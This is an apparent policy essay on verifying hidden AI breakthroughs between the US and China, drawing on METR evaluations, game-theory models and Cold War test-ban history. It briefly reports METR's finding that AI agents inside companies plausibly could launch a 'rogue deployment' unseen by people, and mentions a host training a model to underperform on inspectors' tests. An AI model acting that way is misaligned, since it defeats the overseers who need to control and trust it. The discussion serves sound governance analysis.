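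A better training algorithm falls between these cases. Its inventors need computing power to test the idea and then to train a full-sized model with it, but they could do both in a known building during ordinary work. Scher and colleagues accept that counting chips would not catch such research. Their draft treaty would restrict the research by law and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers.

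### Whether limited computing power rules out a large secret lead

The most reassuring argument is that better methods still need computing power. By the UN panel's figures, China has about a fifth of America's capacity in the largest known AI clusters. If each country put the same share of its capacity into one model, China would need methods five times as efficient to match the American result. If methods normally become three times as efficient each year, China would need a secret advantage worth about a year and a half of everyone else's progress.

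Such an advantage looks unlikely if companies have few important secrets. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* argues that this is the case, since open-weight models are not far behind closed ones despite less computing power and worse data. Figures from inside the companies also suggest that AI is less useful for research than some forecasts imply. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared the length of tasks that models complete in real work with estimates extrapolated from benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. An AI system that still fails at much of a laboratory's daily work is less likely to have put that laboratory years ahead unnoticed.

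Progress can speed up without a matching increase in computing power. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and that it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. An observer who tracked only the growth in a company's computing power could therefore miss a doubling in its rate of progress. Anthropic still has far more computing power than most developers, so its case does not show that a small laboratory could speed up in the same way.

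Redwood Research's argument also doesn't cover new secret methods, because an open-weight model reveals only methods that developers have already put into a released model. Open-weight models are good evidence that past secrets did not last long, but they cannot rule out a new one that is three months old, which may be long enough to frighten a rival government. A count of chips in China also leaves out those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

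A secret Chinese system years ahead of anything in America is therefore very unlikely as long as China has much less computing power. A lead of a few months is harder to rule out. Beijing can take much less reassurance from this argument, because American companies have the computing power that a large secret advance would need.

### Disclosure by the companies

The least intrusive way to cover unreleased models is to ask developers what they have. In early September, OpenAI described how it was using AI to speed up its own research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist warned at the same time of growing dangers and called for voluntary slowdowns by companies and mandatory safety rules. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August risk report referred to two internal models. In disclosures like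 these, the company decides what to reveal and doesn't have to say what it has left out.

Some of these disclosures are believable because they are unflattering. A company trying only to impress investors would not have volunteered that its agents fail three-quarters of the time at an important kind of programming. But a foreign government would worry more that a company was understating its progress, and in one documented case the public version of a report was more reassuring than the private one.

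Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the factor below two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which read both versions, calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

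METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The difference was small, but it concerned the number that readers were likely to remember. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and asked questions that were too coarse. A government reading only Anthropic's own account would not have known about these problems, which came to light because the company let an outsider check its work.

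### Confidential submissions

Companies might reveal more to a trusted organization that published only combined results. METR has tried something close to this. Its progress report for November 2025 described a plan to assess each developer separately and merge the findings into public assessments of the whole industry (METR, 2025). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first of these assessments, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

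METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that METR had access to the most capable internal models at all four companies and to unpublished information on how staff used them. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* says that METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which unpublished evidence could appear in public. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

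The pilot also showed that companies will sometimes accept an uncomfortable result. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. But a report on who was ahead would be more sensitive than METR's study of the danger from these agents.

The choice of statistic would matter a great deal in such a report. Suppose four companies each submit the number of months by which their best internal model leads their public ones. Three answer two months and the fourth answers ten. The average is four months, which might alarm nobody, even though one company has made the kind of leap that a rival fears. Publishing the largest answer without naming the company would be much more informative, but with only four companies, the others might soon guess whose it was. The collector would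 also need to publish American and Chinese results separately, because the comparison between them matters most to the two governments.

A rival could reasonably believe the results if it trusted the collector and the collector had tested the models itself. If the collector only added up what companies told it, one dishonest submission could make the published figure worthless. Readers could not find the error, because the scheme would keep individual answers secret.

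### Early access for one government

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives the US government a way to examine some AI models before their release. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told several agencies to create a classified process for testing how well models can attack and defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

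Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

The 30-day period is tied to a planned release, so it might never apply to a model that a company kept for its own use. The company could still ask the government to classify a model under development, but the order does not require this. The tests also cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing its successor could fall below the threshold.

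Tanner and colleagues note that the order gives no purpose for the access period beyond identifying covered models. It is also unclear how the scheme relates to CAISI, which has separate agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. CAISI publishes some of its findings, including reports on Chinese models, but the NSA's benchmarking process is classified. The order allows the government to share results with developers and researchers but makes no provision for sharing them with foreign governments.

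The arrangement is probably more likely to alarm a foreign rival than to reassure it. Officials in Beijing will not see the results, and would have little reason to believe a summary from an agency that spies on them. They might also infer that American intelligence can try the most powerful hacking tools before the intended victims know the tools exist. The scheme could still help a shared assessment indirectly, if Washington learned enough from it to recognise exaggerated claims about AI.

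### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic went further on 15 October by giving METR employee-level access to its internal systems, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), compares the six METR staff to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study or test AI models. Each has an agreed area of work and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

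METR's study of Anthropic is the best example so far of what assessors can learn inside a company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people that spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. The team examined test results for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

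The main result, that progress was "twice as fast", is uncertain. METR compared progress on clearly specified tasks since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025, and said it would not be surprised if the true ratio were nearer 1.3 or 3. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. That lower figure may be because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. Even so, the assessment revealed more about progress inside the company than tests of public models alone could have.

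METR reports that Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." This concern is fair and will arise in any assessment of this kind, because the details that would best prove a breakthrough are often the ones that would help a rival copy it.

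METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see how much they have to take on trust, which most published assessments do not show. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so readers who saw all of it might still have disagreed.

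An official in Beijing would have several reasons to doubt METR's report. METR is an American organisation, its access depends on the company's goodwill, and its conclusion suited Amodei, who had argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that the industry should slow down. A suspicious reader might see the report as part of that campaign. Anyone who believed it would hardly have been reassured. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put AI less than a year from fully improving itself.

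Embedded evaluators are nonetheless the most practical source for a shared assessment. The International AI Safety Report could cite METR's findings without its own access to the models, and state which parts rested on redacted evidence. More could be requested if the companies admitted evaluators from countries that both Beijing and Washington trusted. The right to request a delay would be a problem in a crisis, when an answer two months late might be worth very little.

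### Testing by rivals

The most intrusive option would be for the United States and China to test each other's unreleased models. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) conclude that verification methods and common protocols are among the better candidates for technical work that rivals could share at an acceptable risk. They consider testing how useful models are for making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons a worse candidate, because the test questions can reveal secrets. They also warn that a hostile partner could hide a backdoor in jointly built software.

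One precedent, the Open Skies Treaty, suggests how countries might test each other's unreleased models. It allowed members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed type and resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft beforehand or provide its own. In an AI version, the host might keep its model on its own isolated computers while the visitors supplied an agreed set of mathematics and programming problems. The visitors would see the answers and scores but not the model's internal workings or training data. Both sides would agree in advance on what they could publish, so that neither could delete an embarrassing result afterwards.

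A rival would have more reason to believe results that its own experts had produced. But a low score would not prove that the host has nothing better, because the host could present last year's model or train a new one to perform badly. The two governments would also have to keep replacing the tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure even in public models.

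To show that it was not hiding a better model, the host would have to account for the computing power it had used. Inspectors could compare its chips and electricity consumption with its records of training runs and look for large amounts of computing that the records did not explain. This would turn the assessment into verification, which would require rights of entry. Inspectors would still miss a research result that cost $650, because it would use too little computing to stand out.

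The company-level arrangements described above all involve American developers. On the Chinese side, the evaluation initiative launched in Geneva in July covers shared benchmarks, not outside access to unreleased models. Anyone can closely examine the open-weight models that Chinese developers release, but this reveals little about the models those developers are training next. Moonshot or DeepSeek could admit a resident team from a Chinese institute on the terms that Anthropic gave METR. Washington would then have the same doubts about that team as Beijing has about METR, unless each side could choose a member of the other's team.

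## How much a finding of no breakthrough should reassure a rival

Suppose experts have examined as much as they can of American and Chinese frontier AI, including some unreleased models, and report no hidden breakthrough. How much this should reassure either government depends on the assessment's detection rate, which is the probability that the experts would have noticed a breakthrough if there was one. If they would have missed any breakthrough, the detection rate is zero and their report should reassure neither government, however honest they are.

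### The arithmetic of "none found"

If a government sees a 10% chance that its rival has made a hidden breakthrough, it should expect a breakthrough in 100 of every 1,000 such cases. Experts who detect 20% of breakthroughs and never raise a false alarm would report "none found" in 980 of those cases, made up of the 900 without a breakthrough and the 80 in which they missed one. After such a report, the government should put the chance of a breakthrough at 80 in 980, or about 8.2%. With a detection rate of 90%, the experts would miss only 10 breakthroughs, and the chance would fall to 10 in 910, or about 1.1%.

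In general, if *p* is the government's first estimate and *d* is the detection rate, the chance of a breakthrough after a report of "none found" is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

The numerator is the chance that a breakthrough happened and the experts missed it, and the denominator is the chance that they report finding nothing, whether or not one happened.

Suppose the government speeds up its own programme whenever it puts the chance above 5%. Setting the formula equal to 5% and solving for *d* shows that the experts need a detection rate of at least about 53%. At 20% they would lower the government's estimate without changing what it does. More frightened governments need much better evidence:

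| First estimate | After "none found", *d* = 20% | After "none found", *d* = 50% | After "none found", *d* = 90% | Detection rate needed to reach 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.2% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 53% |
| 30% | 25.5% | 17.6% | 4.1% | 88% |
| 50% | 44.4% | 33.3% | 9.1% | 95% |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows how often an AI assessment would detect a hidden breakthrough, and few governments would put a number on how likely they think one is. But whatever the numbers, a report reassures the most worried governments least.

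A single detection rate can also mislead, because some breakthroughs are much easier to find than others. Suppose the government's 10% fear is split evenly between a secret computing site, which the experts would find 90% of the time, and a new training method, which they would find 10% of the time. After "none found", the chance of a secret site drops from 5% to 0.5%, but the chance of a new method drops only from 5% to 4.7%. The government can stop looking for secret sites but should worry about new methods almost as much as before. An assessment would therefore be more useful if it included an estimated detection rate for each kind of breakthrough.

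Repeated reports add much reassurance only if they would miss different breakthroughs. Four independent reports that found nothing, each with a 20% chance of detecting a breakthrough, would lower the 10% estimate to about 4%. But if all four panels read the same benchmarks and company documents, they would mostly miss the same breakthroughs, and the later reports would add very little to the first. A report also provides no evidence about a breakthrough that happened after the experts stopped collecting evidence.

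Occasional false alarms only slightly weaken the reassurance from a finding of no breakthrough. If experts detected 90% of breakthroughs and raised a false alarm in 10% of the cases where there was none, a report of "none found" would still lower a rival's estimate of the chance of a breakthrough from 10% to 1.2%. But when the experts did announce a breakthrough, they would be wrong half the time. Experts who report every suspicion to avoid missing a breakthrough may therefore cause the scare they were meant to prevent.

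### Why a rival would doubt the authors

The example so far assumes that the government trusts the authors. Suppose instead that Beijing reads a report on American AI whose authors would catch 90% of breakthroughs if nobody interfered. Beijing thinks that if the United States had a breakthrough, there is a 50% chance that American officials or companies would mislead the authors or press them to keep quiet. That halves the detection rate to 45%. A finding of no breakthrough then lowers Beijing's estimate that one exists from 10% to 5.8%, which is still above the 5% threshold. Even perfect instruments would raise the detection rate only to 50%, which isn't enough to bring the estimate below the threshold. With the original instruments, the authors could do so only by convincing Beijing that the chance of interference was no more than about 42%.

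How much a finding of no breakthrough should reassure a rival depends on how the Americans would behave if they had something to hide. A company's record of opening its files to outsiders for years in ordinary times is only weak evidence of what it would do after a discovery worth hiding.

Suspicion of this kind is reasonable, because governments often gain by misreporting their strength. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why two states that would both lose by fighting don't reach a settlement first. In one of Fearon's examples, two states bargain over $100, and a war would cost each $20. If both are certain of winning, each expects $80 from a war and refuses to settle for less, but there is only $100 to divide. Rational governments with the same information should not disagree like this. In principle, they could pool what they know, arrive at a common estimate and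 find a bargain both prefer to war. A shared assessment is meant to help governments pool what they know about AI and reach a common estimate of its progress.

But each side also wants a good bargain. A government may exaggerate its strength to deter a challenge or win concessions, or hide its strength if revealing it would leave the government vulnerable or spoil a surprise attack. In Fearon's model, if an announcement carries no penalty or risk for the government making it, the rival makes the same demand whatever it hears. Beijing would likewise ignore an American statement that the United States had no secret system, because American officials would say so whether or not it was true.

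Concealment can backfire. In notes on the 1904 war between Russia and Japan, Fearon quotes the historian Ian Nish, who observed that many Russians had a very low opinion of the Japanese military, perhaps because the Japanese army had deliberately kept its strength secret. The British, who had recently become Japan's allies, had a more accurate view.

A shared assessment can help only if its authors have better evidence than the governments' own statements. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, makes this point about mediators. If each side knows that its rival will believe the mediator, it has as much reason to bluff to the mediator as to the rival. In AI, independent evidence might come from tests the authors run themselves.

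### Why neutral experts may not be believed

Kydd explains why neutral authors can fail to allay suspicion. In the model, a government must decide how much to demand from an opponent that may or may not be willing to fight, and a mediator has imperfect information about whether it is. If the mediator reports that the opponent is weak, the government will demand more and the risk of war will rise, while a report that the opponent will fight has the opposite effect. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore always report that the opponent will fight. The government knows this, so it learns nothing from the report.

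A mediator who partly shares the government's aims is easier to believe. They would like the government to demand more if it could do so without starting a war, so their advice to hold back is probably sincere. But a mediator who wanted the larger demand at almost any risk of war would not be believable.

Kydd compares two cases. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, tried to convince Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Haig sympathised with Britain, and the Argentine leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, replied, "The British won't fight." In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a NATO invasion of Kosovo seriously. Russia was friendly to Serbia, and Milosevic gave way. The comparison fits the theory, although by then Milosevic had also endured more than two months of bombing.

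Telling a government that its rival has made no AI breakthrough encourages restraint, so experts who want above all to prevent a race have a reason to say it even when they are unsure. Beijing might therefore put more trust in a Chinese expert who had seen the American evidence, because that expert would want to warn Beijing if the Americans had pulled ahead. Washington could rely on an American expert in the same way. On this reasoning, a panel needs members from both countries so that each government has an expert who would have warned it of a rival's breakthrough. Kydd's argument was about an opponent's willingness to fight, and this reasoning extends it to technical progress.

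Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, found that mediators fail to build trust between two sides if they favour one side or care only about cooperation. Those who succeed care about the dispute but hold a moderate position, and a reputation for honesty can also help. A panel might therefore need experts whom each government regards as its own, but who have moderate views and a record of unwelcome findings. Without such a record, readers can't tell whether the panel would report something alarming. The UN panel began to build one in September, when it criticised current training methods.

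### When both sides are afraid

If both governments are afraid, each must also consider what the other will do out of fear. In Schelling's model of the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, fear did not spiral when rational players knew the odds. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, did find a spiral when they assumed that neither government knows how reluctant the other is to arm.

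In the model, two governments decide at the same moment whether to build new weapons. Most governments would be happiest if neither built, but for every government the worst outcome is to hold back while the other builds. Building has drawbacks, which may be financial, political or moral, and each government knows only how large its own are. For a few governments, the drawbacks are so small that they would build no matter what the other did.

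Suppose a government loses 10 points if its rival has the weapons and it doesn't, and gains 0.4 points if it has them and its rival doesn't. Building them costs each government between 0 and 8 points, with every value equally likely. The 5% of governments whose cost is below 0.4 points will always build. A government facing a 5% chance of an armed rival will build if its own cost is below 0.88 points, the average value of building (0.4 × 95% plus 10 × 5%). That covers 11% of governments. But when the chance of an armed rival is 11%, 18% of governments build, and the share then rises to 27%, 37%, 50%, 65% and 82%. After one more step every government builds, even though 95% of them would have preferred that nobody did.

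Baliga and Sjöström give an exact condition for the fear to spread to everyone. For every possible cost of building, the share of governments whose cost is no higher, multiplied by the loss from being caught without weapons, must be at least as large as that cost. The fear stops spreading if too few governments need only a little persuasion. If 5% were bent on building and all the others had costs of at least 4 points, a 5% risk would persuade nobody else.

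In this model, a report that merely lowers the estimated chance of a breakthrough does little to prevent a race. If a government with a breakthrough would certainly race, the chance of a breakthrough replaces the 5% in the example. Lowering it to 1% means only that everyone builds after 14 steps of reasoning instead of 8. Real officials probably don't reason through 14 steps, so a reassuring report might do more good than the model predicts. The result also depends on each government being very unsure of the other's costs. According to Fearon, the political scientist Robert Powell denied that reciprocal fear arises between rational adversaries at all.

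Talk can sometimes stop the spread, even when nobody can enforce a promise. In the second part of the model, each government first sends a friendly or a hostile message. The most reluctant and the most aggressive governments both send friendly messages, because both want the rival to hold back. Those in between care most about matching the rival's choice and send hostile messages. If both messages are hostile, each government learns that the other would rather not build if its rival doesn't, so neither builds. If one is friendly and the other hostile, both build. If both are friendly, the reluctant governments hold back and the aggressive ones build.

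This works because the in-between governments, through which fear of the aggressive few had spread to everyone else, have identified themselves. If aggressive governments are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero. Reluctant governments still risk trusting the wrong rival. In 1935 Hitler offered to limit the German fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's, with no intention of keeping the agreement. Britain accepted, although its leaders found it hard to assess his true military strength.

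Baliga and Sjöström expect talk to fail in two situations. If the danger comes from a faulty warning system, promises can't fix the system. If striking first brings a large advantage, a government may attack even when it expects its rival to hold back. Some strategists think superintelligence would bring such an advantage. If they are right, friendly messages would be useless.

### Private reassurance and public reports

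A secret report of no breakthrough can calm the government that reads it without calming its rival. If American intelligence secretly learned that China had made no breakthrough, Washington would relax, but Beijing would not know this. Beijing might still expect a frightened America to race, and so start racing first.

A public report makes its finding common knowledge, which means that each government knows the other has read it, and knows that the other knows this too. This matters because the spread of fear depends on each government's guesses about the other's guesses. Baliga and Sjöström show that if even one government's costs became common knowledge, and that government was clearly reluctant to build, mutual restraint would again be possible. An AI assessment can remove one reason for thinking that a rival is about to start racing, though it can't reveal how badly a government wants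 to race.

But even if both governments read the report, only one may believe it. If Beijing suspects that Washington dismissed the finding, it will be as worried as before. Each government would help by publicly accepting the finding, even if it already believed it. The announcement would be more convincing if it were politically difficult to reverse. For example, a president who told voters there was no sign of a Chinese breakthrough would find it awkward to ask Congress for an emergency programme a month later.

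### When accurate information makes a race more dangerous

There is a serious case against telling rivals the truth about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety precautions, from none (0) to all (1). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works safely equals the winner's safety level. If it does not work safely, the resulting disaster is equally bad for everyone. Teams can also be more or less hostile to each other, and at full hostility a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

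Armstrong and colleagues compare what happens when teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. With two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Hostility | Range of capability | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Full | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half | 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

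When every team's capability is public, how many precautions the leader takes depends on the size of its lead. At full hostility, a team that is 0.3 points ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3, because any more would let the second team overtake it by skipping precautions. This leaves a 70% chance of disaster. A team that is a full point ahead can take every precaution and still win. When teams know only their own capability, a strong team can take more precautions because it is probably ahead, so the danger is greatest when both teams happen to be weak.

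The result is only a partial argument against openness, because public information is safer than private in the last row of the table, where hostility is lower and the teams are closer in ability. Total ignorance is always safest in the model, but it is no longer possible in AI, since every company knows its own models and publishes scores for many of them.

### How decisive the race is

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped this assumption, because a weaker research team sometimes gets lucky. In their model, a state with score *k*<sub>1</sub> beats a rival with score *k*<sub>2</sub> with probability

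*e*<sup>*mk*<sub>1</sub></sup> / (*e*<sup>*mk*<sub>1</sub></sup> + *e*<sup>*mk*<sub>2</sub></sup>)

Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably a small lead results in victory. A side with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time if *m* is 1, about 65% if *m* is 6, and over 99% if *m* is 50.

In a simulation with high hostility, public information was more dangerous than private information when *m*, which measures how strongly a lead determines the winner, was above 6, and safer when it was below. If a small lead guarantees victory, two states that learn they are nearly level have a strong incentive to drop their precautions. If luck matters a great deal, dropping precautions gains them little. Public information then helps mainly by showing a state that is far behind that it has little to gain from a dangerous gamble.

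Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that races become more decisive as scientists learn what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States knew enough to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it spent heavily and accepted greater risks. A shared assessment would therefore become more dangerous as a race progresses.

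It is hard to judge where AI stands on this scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is difficult to measure, and in 2023 they cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Rendall and colleagues report that forecasts have since shortened quickly and that many people now expect AGI within ten years. If the race is nearing its end, the argument for openness is weaker than it was in 2023. But the race may have no clear finish. A company that reaches a new level of ability a few months early doesn't win in the model's sense if its rivals can catch up.

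A further result is that both sides take fewer precautions when the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, because neither gets the full benefit of its own care. That condition fits two countries whose laboratories are both running powerful AI systems fairly well, which makes matters worse for AI.

### What the historical cases support

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their theory with four cases. Sputnik publicly showed the United States that it was slightly behind, and the country hurried to launch its own satellite less than four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Most countries far behind in nuclear weapons know it, and accept a treaty that bars them from building any. In the fourth case, the missile gap, they suggest that a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the American buildup.

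The missile gap is the closest of these cases to the fear of a hidden AI breakthrough, but it only partly supports the claim that the truth would have calmed Washington. The United States had about 40 ICBMs when it learned of its mistake in 1961, and more than 1,000 by 1965. Planners may have ordered some of these missiles before the correction, but learning the truth did not end the buildup.

The history of the atomic bomb is just as ambiguous. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who said in 1947 that he would have done nothing to support the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. They also cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear planner, who noted that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. Learning that a rival is behind may not slow a project if, by then, there are other reasons to continue it.

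These cases also show a gap in Armstrong and colleagues' three comparisons, in which teams may lack information but never hold false beliefs. A government that overestimates its rival can take more risks than one that knows the truth, and a shared assessment is meant to prevent this harm. The finding that secrecy can be safer than knowledge doesn't show that a false belief is safer than a true one.

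### A true report of a close race or a large lead

A finding of no breakthrough also indicates the size of the gap. If published tests put Chinese models two to nine months behind American ones and neither side has anything much better in secret, the race is close. That would relieve American officials who had feared a secret Chinese leap. But officials on both sides who had thought their country comfortably ahead or hopelessly behind might decide that skipping a few safety tests could determine who wins the race. Which effect is stronger depends on what officials believed before, which a panel can't control.

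One advantage of a close race is that a state that thinks it can still win has less reason to attack. But Katzke and Futerman point out that a state will keep thinking so only if the race is too close for anyone to spare time for safety.

A true report of a large lead would reverse these effects. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader could take every precaution. But the model leaves out war, and a visible lead brings back the danger of preventive attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay that builds on Fearon, traces most of the danger to promises that can't be enforced. A leader may sincerely promise not to use its advantage, but a rival can't hold it to that promise once the advantage is overwhelming. Better information would not help, because both sides would already agree on who was ahead.

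The side that is behind could also gamble on an unsafe system. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that this side avoids risky technology unless it catches up, as long as the rivals are only moderately hostile or the side behind is not very capable. But related work that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe finds that when hostility is high, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous. Reporting a large lead is therefore safest between rivals that are not very hostile, but those rivals are also the least likely to need such a report.

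The assessors could try to limit the harm by reporting only whether anyone had made a sudden leap, without measuring the lead. This would reveal little about released models, which anybody can already test, and would still answer the question a frightened government is asking. But it would not help if they found a leap. They might then want to publish nothing, but after several years of regular reports of "none found", both governments would learn almost as much from a missed report as from an announcement.

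## What happened when Cold War rivals assessed technical facts together

American and Soviet experts met several times during the Cold War to settle technical facts that their governments disputed. They argued over whether anyone could detect a secret nuclear test, how to warn of a surprise attack, and how many soldiers each side had in Central Europe. Only one of four such attempts produced findings that both sides continued to accept, and it took twenty years.

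### A network to detect nuclear tests

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did the same. Western officials feared that a closed country could go on testing in secret, so President Eisenhower proposed that experts first study whether anyone could detect a violation. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. American, British, French and Canadian scientists formed one Western team, while the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania each sent a delegation.

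The experts agreed fairly easily on how to detect explosions in the lower atmosphere and the oceans. Underground tests were harder, because a deep explosion gives off only seismic waves, as earthquakes do. The experts' one method for telling the two apart was to look at the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. An earthquake pulls as well as pushes, so at some stations the ground should first move down. The Western scientists wanted clear readings from at least five stations.

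At first the conference aimed for a network that could identify explosions of one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tons of TNT. The Western team calculated that this would take about 650 stations worldwide, and the Soviet delegation proposed about 100. They settled on five kilotons and 160 to 170 stations. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) credits this compromise to William Penney, who led the British delegation. Penney expected the network to identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. That would leave 20 to 100 doubtful events a year for inspectors to visit, but the experts did not settle who could order a visit.

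*Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account for American intelligence officers, describes how the Soviet side gave way when the evidence went against it. Soviet scientists had calculated from theory how far away a station could pick up the sound of an explosion. Overnight, three Western scientists analysed more than 200 measurements from real tests and found much shorter ranges. The Soviet delegation accepted the Western text with minor changes. After weeks of apparently waiting for instructions, it also accepted sampling flights over Soviet territory with foreign observers on board.

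Many of the American delegates had suspected that the Soviets wanted a weak system so that they could test in secret while the West stopped. According to Scoville, all the Western representatives who discussed the matter changed their minds during the conference. The Soviet side kept pressing for a more sensitive network, which made no sense for a country planning to cheat. This is the clearest sign in the four cases that joint work can correct a belief about a rival's intentions, though only among those who took part. Critics at home, such as the physicist Edward Teller, called the conference a Soviet propaganda victory.

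Eisenhower responded to the report the next day by proposing formal talks on a test ban, to begin on 31 October, and offering to suspend American tests for a year from the start of the talks.

### How two explosions undid the agreement

The finding on underground tests rested on a single explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. In October 1958 the United States set off eight more in Nevada as part of the Hardtack II series. Two of them gave useful seismic readings, and their signals were only about 60% as strong as scientists had expected from Rainier. This meant a five-kiloton test would resemble a smaller earthquake than the experts had assumed. Because smaller earthquakes are far more common, the network would face many more events that might be tests. American seismologists concluded that the experts' statements about five-kiloton tests applied more nearly to 20-kiloton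 tests.

The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that officials meeting on 30 December worried that the press would publish the story first, and decided to tell the Soviet delegation before the public. Ambassador James Wadsworth, the chief negotiator, thought the Soviets would be suspicious at first but would probably accept the data. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles would have kept the information private and let Moscow take the blame when the talks failed.

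Wadsworth told the Soviets about the data on 5 January 1959, and they refused to consider it. They objected that the Americans had used different seismometers from those the conference had specified. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton tests, far more than the 20 to 100 the experts had estimated.

Another American, Albert Latter, worked out how to muffle a nuclear test. If a bomb goes off in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock springs back without deforming permanently, and the seismic signal might be up to 300 times weaker. Soviet officials asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways to evade it. A joint working group took up both problems in late 1959. Its Soviet members eventually conceded that the theory was sound, though unproven in practice. The group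 could not agree on a common statement, so each delegation attached its own conclusions.

The correction proved less accurate than the original report. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew that almost no earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China looked like five-kiloton explosions. Romney had estimated 100 to 500 a year. Richards and Zavales calculate that the network proposed in 1958, which nobody built, would have detected events about a tenth the size of those the United States was asking to be able to detect in 1963. Muffling explosions also proved difficult. By 1965, an American project had spent more than $3.2 million on a test cavity without starting to build it.

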